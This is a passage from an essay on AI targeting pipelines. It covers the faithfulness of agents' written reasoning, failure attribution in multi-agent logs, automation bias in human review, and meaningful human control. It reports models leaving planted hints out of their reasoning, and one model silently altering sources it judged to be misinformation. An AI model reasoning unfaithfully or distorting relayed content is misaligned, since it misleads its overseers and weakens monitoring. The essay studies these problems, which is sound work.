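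Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time and in the answer only about 28.6 per cent. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The count is rough, but the gap matters in a chain because the next agent may receive only the answer. Developers can fix this part of the problem by passing the reasoning along or at least storing it.

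*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. This evidence matters because planted hints are artificial, and a model that leaves one out of its reasoning may be open about everything else. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

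### When the action follows the words

The hint tests may understate how faithful agents' written reasoning is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in a review of the debate that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, and may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent that has to keep track of twenty files can't skip the reasoning so easily.

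In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers gave two small agents a history in which a file was either locked or unlocked. Neither agent moved the locked file when using reasoning written for the locked version. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, one agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which paired the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another. The agent's preferred action matched the substituted reasoning in 68.9 per cent of 396 pairs.

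An agent's written reasoning can therefore influence its action, but may still omit whatever influenced the reasoning. The hint tests measure this omission. If the colonel's note leads an agent to write four bad reasons, and those reasons lead it to recommend a strike, both kinds of experiment would have given the correct result.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for the gap inside the reasoning itself, with agents that played poker. Each agent wrote its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it was applying and its decision on labelled lines. The agents almost always did what they had decided: the action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (When Wang used a crude text search to find the decision in free-form reasoning, the apparent rate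 for Haiku was 26 per cent, because the search often picked out a move the agent had only considered.)

More often, the decision didn't follow from the written reasoning. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the break-even chance at 16.7 per cent, and restated a rule to raise if the difference was more than 5 points. It then called, which was more cautious, because the hand was "marginal". These mistakes made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could analyse, and all but one of the 218 were on the cautious side. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. They made up only 8 per cent of the errors for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the problem varies between models, and a targeting agent might not err towards caution.

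Anyone can catch such a mistake by comparing the lines, but a summarising agent can make one that is harder to see. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that had to relay sources they were inclined to reject. In 65 per cent of the reasoning records from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then failed to relay it faithfully. GPT-4o more often changed the content without mentioning this in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81 per cent of cases. These models are now old, but the same problem could arise in intelligence work. An analyst who asks for a summary of an enemy broadcast wants to know what the broadcast claimed, including the lies. Reasoning that rejects those claims as false looks responsible, so a reviewer also needs the instruction and the source to tell that the summary is wrong.

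*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unsupported reasoning in memory and use it in later steps.

### Defining the faulty step

Even if every agent wrote faithful reasoning, someone would still have to find the mistake in a long log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this task an exact definition. Let τ be a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that results if we replace agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action and let the later steps adjust. The mistake is decisive if

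Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the faulty step is the earliest.

Suppose the search agent presents the nine-year-old map entry as current at step 2. At step 5, the recommending agent overlooks a report that the phone belongs to a baker. Correcting either mistake would take the lorry off the list, so both are decisive, and step 2 is the faulty step under the definition. The error may become visible only at step 7, in the summary. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the decisive step from the later step where the symptom appears.

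*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the faulty step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. If a checking agent at step 6 is supposed to verify dates and misses the old entry, the faulty step is step 6, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it would still be step 2.

The choice of definition also matters outside software. If we treat the human operator as the last checking agent, her approval would tend to count as the faulty step under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, however little she could have known. The definition that picks the earliest mistake would tend to place the fault with the agents or the people who maintain the map.

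Both rules also depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish when a system's behavior varies from run to run. Nilayam and Nayak's commercial pipelines often took a different route when given the same input twice. If a corrected run succeeds once, it may have succeeded by chance rather than because of the correction.

### How often the search succeeds

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. The agents were trying to answer practical questions that required web searches, files and calculations. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the faulty step in each log. This took them 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

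The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistakes in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Of the three methods, reading the whole log at once was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. The best method for finding the faulty step was reading the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the faulty step less often than random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps. The methods were more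 accurate when their results were combined across many logs, and they correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures.

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that this made it impossible to identify the mistake reliably in at least 21 per cent of the logs. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool results and system settings, and kept the systems so that a tester could rerun them. An agent that searched the full logs found the faulty step 30.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when it saw only outputs. Reruns raised the success rate to 33.3 per cent.

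In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested newer models on Who&When. The best model found the faulty step in 52.4 per cent of the short logs, which average nine steps, and 39.3 per cent of the long ones, which average 29.

| Test | What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
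| Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
| The same | Full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same | Full logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026, short logs | Outputs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| The same, long logs | Outputs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

For Zheng and colleagues, the table gives the best score by any model in each column. Their percentages imply test sets of only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so 39.3 per cent is 11 of the long logs, and two or three more correct answers would noticeably change the score. Models have still clearly improved a lot since 2025, even though the newer ones lacked the full inputs that helped the older ones so much. A current model with complete logs would probably do better than any row in the table.

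Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on models' internal activity to pick out the faulty step. Qwen 7B, a small model, found the step in 14.3 per cent of the short logs when given the best prompt, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6 per cent. They conclude that models contain information about the mistake that does not appear in their output. This may be partly right, but the probes were trained on logs labelled by experts and the prompted model had no such examples, so some of the difference could come from the probes learning what those experts tend to label.

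Average accuracy also hides a large difference between early and late faults. In Magentic-One, one of TraceElephant's systems, a central agent plans the work and assigns it to specialists, and a bad plan can look reasonable until something that depends on it breaks. Models found the faulty step in 52 per cent of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it was in the first third, and most of this system's failures began early.

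### Explaining a run instead of a prediction

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that feature attribution and other ways of explaining single predictions don't carry over to chains of agents. One of its arguments is that Shapley values need a result for every combination of parts. Most combinations make no sense in a chain, because an agent that plans from a description of a scene can't do anything if we remove the agent that writes the description.

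This argument proves less than it seems to, because even though we can't remove an agent, we can replace its output with a corrected one, as Nushi and colleagues did with their captioning system. We can then actually run the system with every combination of corrected and original outputs. If only the search agent made a mistake, it gets all the credit for the repair, and if the run succeeds only after we correct two agents, each gets half. The obstacle is the amount of work, since four agents give 16 combinations and somebody has to know what each agent should have written.

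Their other arguments are harder to answer. An image model's heat map, a language model's attention scores and a list of database queries have no common unit, so nobody can add them up to find the faulty stage. Errors also take time to appear. A misread image may limit an agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a failure only at the seventh step. An accurate explanation of the seventh step would show that the agent responded sensibly to bad information.

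*Interpreting Agentic Systems* contains no experiments, but *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does. They first applied SHAP and LIME to classifiers that sort job adverts. With the simpler classifier, the ranking of important words stayed much the same when they altered the text slightly, with a correlation of 0.86. This measures stability, and a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. They then collected logs from an agent that handled 50 airline bookings and had GPT-5 check each log against six rules, such as keeping an accurate record of the situation.

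The agent broke that rule in 52.6 per cent of failed runs (about 10 of 19) and 19.4 per cent of successful ones (about 6 of 31). It succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs where it broke the rule and 73.5 per cent of the others. These numbers are small, and the 19 failures don't quite match the 22 that the paper reports elsewhere.

To compare this with attribution, the researchers reduced each run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a simple model to predict success from them and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP showed which rules mattered most overall, but it could hardly show where a particular run went wrong, since the flags contain no steps. The experiment therefore shows only that attribution over a summary of the runs can't locate a fault, not that attribution can't in general. The more useful result is that checking the log gave a specific complaint about each run. However, the complaints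 came from another language model, and a flag didn't always mean failure; the airline agent misused its tools more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

Chaduvula and colleagues call written reasoning "necessary but insufficient", because an agent's account of its actions may differ from what it does. They recommend storing the reasoning with the agent's tool calls and their results, the evidence it retrieved and the outcome of any checks, so that a reader can compare them.

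### Reading the log after a strike and before one

Such a record is much more useful to an investigator than a neural network's weights. She can see what each agent had read when it made its recommendation, compare its stated plan with the queries it sent, and rerun the chain with one input changed. In the case of the Chinese ship, a full log of the chatbot session could have shown which documents led to the conclusion about the cargo. But she needs the developers to have kept the log, and Zhu and colleagues observe that few deployed systems record their reasoning and intermediate states in detail. The hint tests also suggest that, even with a full log, she shouldn't treat an agent's reasons as a complete list of causes. She would have to confirm them with reruns.

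The operator doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong, whereas every accuracy in the table comes from runs that had already failed. These figures therefore don't measure how often a model would report a faulty step in a sound recommendation, and an operator who got too many false alarms would soon have to ignore them. Nobody knows the correct answer before a strike, either. Without it, the model's accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent on TraceElephant's full logs.

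She also has far less time. At the experts' pace of 27 minutes per log, she would need 27 hours to review the 60 candidates in the lorry's queue, longer than the whole first day of strikes on Iran.

Labelled lines like Wang's would be more practical, because software can check them instantly. The recommending agent would have to state its evidence, its rule and its decision, and the interface would warn the operator if the decision didn't follow. This check would have caught Haiku when it called instead of raising. It would not have caught the larger share of Haiku's errors, the 37.8 per cent that came from a bad estimate of the chance of winning. Likewise, if the agent wrote "site: military" from the old map entry and then applied its rule correctly, its recommendation about the lorry would pass the check.

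## What explanations and time pressure do to human judgement

An explanation or a log helps an operator only if it improves her decisions about what to approve. Researchers can measure this by giving people a mix of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they accept.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct use | Over-reliance |
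| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good outputs because they come from a machine.

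Military history has examples of both tendencies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to the deaths, as did a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. The usual example of a correct rejection, which Keating recalls, is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false.

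A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. Suppose 90 of 100 recommended targets are right. An operator who approves all of them makes 90 correct decisions. A second operator approves 85 of the right targets and 5 of the wrong ones. She also makes 90 correct decisions, but she orders 5 wrong strikes instead of 10. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* likewise provides little evidence about over-reliance, because all the advice in that study was correct and participants had no wrong advice to reject.

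Errors of omission are harder to study. If the detector gives a real launcher a score of 0.79, the operator never sees it and has nothing to reject. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that this differs from classic automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Most of the experiments below measure only what people do with outputs they can see.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

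An explanation may fail to help because it is unfaithful to the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled this out by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula that used either two features of the flat or eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

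People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions more closely.

The experiment also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

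Information overload seems to be the cause. When the researchers added a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where they had to estimate each price before seeing any model. While working out how the points add up, an operator with a perfectly readable scorecard could likewise fail to notice that the "military compound" has a playground.

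*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) identifies a flaw in earlier studies that found explanations helpful. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy. Letting the AI decide alone would have improved accuracy further.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI, using the LIME method, did not change accuracy significantly (88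 per cent).

The average stayed steady, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there.

The researchers also tried giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly, because doubting the AI's answer didn't always help them work out the right one.

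The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants diagnosed the cause of patients' respiratory failure and were right about 73 per cent of the time unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray it had used.

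The researchers then gave the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points, to about 62 per cent. The heat maps showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features such as bone density, but this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. I find this the most worrying result of the three, because the users were professionals and the explanation showed them the fault.

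Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions. Adding saliency heat maps brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

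*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

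Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
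|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an operator who can't recognise a launcher under a tarpaulin is probably also bad at judging when the detector is wrong.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. It found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

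The update qualifies the earlier finding on explanations, because studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. But this doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people accept 80 per cent of its answers whether they are right or wrong. They accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. If explanations raise acceptance to 90 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, the total rises to 82, but people accept 9 of the 10 wrong answers instead of 8.

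The finding is also exploratory, since studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other respects. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, so the update is also the product of a layered pipeline. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand, and warn that early errors can affect every later step.

Dividing the work between human and AI looks more promising. In the update, teams did better when the two handled different parts of the task, even compared with whichever was better alone. This finding is also exploratory, and the 2024 analysis contained only three such experiments. In the lorry pipeline, the operator could find out whether the yard is still a depot instead of second-guessing the detector.

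### Cadets, soldiers and aircraft

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks like their real ones, and the few studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker evidence. This suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem, although Jabbour's study of clinicians shows that experts can still be badly misled.

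Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to war. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong and attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when given AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to take advice, not just automation bias.

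Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked at right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but that description made little difference to the civilians.

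Training may explain this, but the study can't prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task from the start. They got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the other group, although the estimates adjust for this difference.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of cases in both groups, but this figure is probably misleading because it appears to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, which is close to the paper's total of 516. So the total can't be limited to rounds in which the cadet and the AI disagreed, and many of the "averse" cadets were presumably already right before they saw the advice.

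A larger military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found a different kind of aversion. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap, and the study found no automation bias.

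This is important evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the machine suggests, though Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. Comparing approval rates for two sources shows which one people trust more, but someone can distrust a system without being able to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. If detailed information increases approval of good and bad recommendations equally, it removes aversion and also increases over-reliance. Participants also know that nobody will die, and they have no commander waiting for the next target.

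Commanders and colleagues can affect an operator's judgement too. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with only a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding. Adding a second person is therefore a weaker safeguard if both people defer to the automated system.

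None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts, who are the people most likely to use a targeting pipeline.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple account of these mixed results. An explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 is hard, but if a program answers "83 and 97", anyone can check the answer in a minute without knowing how the program found it. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow such easy checks, whatever the explanation.

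This fits the experiments well. The heat map of an elderly patient's bones showed that the model's answer had a poor basis, but the clinician still had to work out what was wrong with the patient. The note about the unusual flat pointed to something people could confirm at a glance. An operator can't do much with "phone: 40 per cent", but "map entry from nine years ago", next to an image of the yard from this morning, gives her something to check. The second message describes the evidence rather than how the model weighed it, so an explanation can be useful to an operator without describing the model.

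Other research supports the hopeful side of this account. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people do check when checking takes little effort. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found that even explanations of wrong predictions could help. When both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the correct answer.

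Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think, for example by having them commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. However, people liked and trusted these systems less, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective measures frustrating, and that too much disruption can worsen their performance.

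Having people commit to an answer before they see the advice isn't a complete solution either. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and the civilians still had an 18 per cent chance of switching to a wrong recommendation. In the lorry pipeline, the operator could form an independent opinion of the vehicle by labelling the raw image before she sees the detector's label, but she can't form one about the phone unless somebody shows her the records behind it.

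### Thirty minutes or twenty seconds

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets. If each check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would require 500 person-hours. To finish in a day, an army would need about 21 reviewers working 24 hours without a break, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could finish in under six hours.

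The last column of the table is a rough estimate of what a reviewer could do in the time available. Each check also includes the ones above it.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | What the check could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | Read the summary and glance at one image |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 | Read the dates of the sources and look at a map of protected sites |
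| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 | Open the original records and study a recent image |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 | Compare old and new images, search the internet for the site and phone whoever keeps the record |

For comparison, participants in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds to decide whether someone had liked a beer or a book, and about a minute to answer a logic question. Twenty seconds is enough to notice that a summary contradicts itself, but not to discover that a well-written one is based on an old map.

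Sixty-three reviewers is not many for an army, but armed forces adopt these systems partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. If each group spent eight hours doing nothing but checking the same 1,000 targets, the larger could give each target 16 hours of staff time and the smaller less than 10 minutes. Real staff do many other jobs, but the comparison shows how much potential checking time is lost when staff are cut.

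As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At half an hour per target, review would take 9,125 hours a year instead of 50. If the military still spent only 50 hours a year on review, each target would get about 10 seconds.

It is less clear how much accuracy people lose when they hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading tissue samples, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the bias's effects on accuracy. The researchers suspect that the way they simulated time pressure may have affected the result. Extra time might also not help much if the system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation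 than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a pipeline improves, its operators may therefore get worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

Even an imperfect check could be worth the effort. Suppose 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a 30-minute review of each target catches half of the errors. The reviews would take 500 person-hours and prevent 50 wrong strikes, or 10 person-hours for each strike prevented. A lorry may have driven away by the time a review ends, but the army can wait half an hour to strike a building that has been on a target list for years, and reviewers could check most such buildings before a war begins.

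Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. Spending five minutes on each of 900 targets and four hours on each of the other 100 would take 475 person-hours, slightly less than the 500 needed to spend half an hour on every target. This works only if most of the wrong targets are among the 100, so the army would need a way to choose those 100 that doesn't depend on the pipeline's confidence scores.

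## What meaningful human control means

Definitions of "meaningful human control" differ mainly in what someone has to know. Some require knowing why the system gave a particular output, some require knowing how it behaves in general, and some require knowing only the conditions under which people can use it safely. People would therefore still disagree about whether a military operator controls the strikes she approves, even if the army gave her all the time she wanted.

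### From a campaign paper to a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group on its government's weapons policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be legal. *Killer Robots* argued that somebody always sets some parameters for a machine's mission, so the promise meant little until the government said how much control was enough.

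They wanted human control over each individual attack, and listed three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why the system has suggested a specific object as a target.
- Action: a person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

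The first requirement includes knowledge of a single output. The lorry summary provides only part of this knowledge because it omits the age of the map entry. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) explains that the phrase refers to control over both selecting and engaging targets. So a pilot who controls the bomb does not have meaningful control if a pipeline has in effect chosen the target.

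The button also appears in the most influential early analysis, Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They imagine someone sitting in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. To find out what is missing, Horowitz and Scharre look at how armed forces use existing weapons. They argue that a definition which rules out long-accepted weapons can't explain what is new about autonomy. In 2014 another campaign group had called for full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off any attack. Horowitz and Scharre point out that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

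Their own definition has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The designers must have built and tested the weapon, and the armed force must have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets this standard, although sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target. The pilot needs facts about the target and a good idea of how the radar and missile behave, but presumably doesn't need to know why the software classified this particular echo as hostile. No one person needs all the information. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the people who chose it, though not with "blind trust". CNAS (2015),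 the think tank that published the paper, told a United Nations meeting that such principles described how people control existing weapons, but took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary.

Some later writers set stricter conditions. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) requires that humans understand how an AI system makes its decisions and have effective means of correcting it. If understanding means following the computation, nobody controls the lorry detector, not even its developers.

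### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted a theory to explain why the person with the light bulb lacks control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility. On this account, people are responsible for an action if they have guidance control over it, which depends on the mental process that led to the action. The process must be the person's own, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that a person acting from it would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances.

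An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street and knows she ought to help, but can't go outside, fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. But someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the result as her own and is responsible for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include machines and the people around them. The first condition becomes tracking. A decision-making system must be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many models or devices stand between a person and the final effect. They make "responsive" precise with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method for finding out whether there are children at a target tracks that fact if two statements are true:

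- If there were children at the target, the method would indicate that there were.
- If there were no children at the target, the method would indicate that there were none.

The system must also change its behaviour when the relevant people's reasons change, so being right so far is not enough. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. It did well on the photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the database entry for the compound in Minab did not change when the building became a school, so it was not tracking the building's use.

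The second condition, tracing, requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements at the same time. This person

- understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of what the system does and the role she has.

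The tracing condition takes its name from cases like drunk driving, where we trace a driver's responsibility for a crash back to the earlier decision to drink. A weapon fails the condition if no one person both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it. This happens, for example, when the programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

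Tracing therefore requires someone to understand how the system behaves in general, but not why the pipeline picked this lorry. That person need not be the operator. Similarly, the system may track the reasons of lawmakers or designers instead of the operator's. An act can also be under meaningful human control and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. The commander is then clearly responsible for a crime.

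### Four properties that engineers can check

An engineer can't simply write "responsive to moral reasons" into a specification, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a design team can work on. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the lorry pipeline.

| Property | Possible example in the lorry pipeline |
|---|---|
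| The team defines the situations in which the system can work and ought to work, and the system stays within them | It proposes only targets with recent imagery, and none next to a school |
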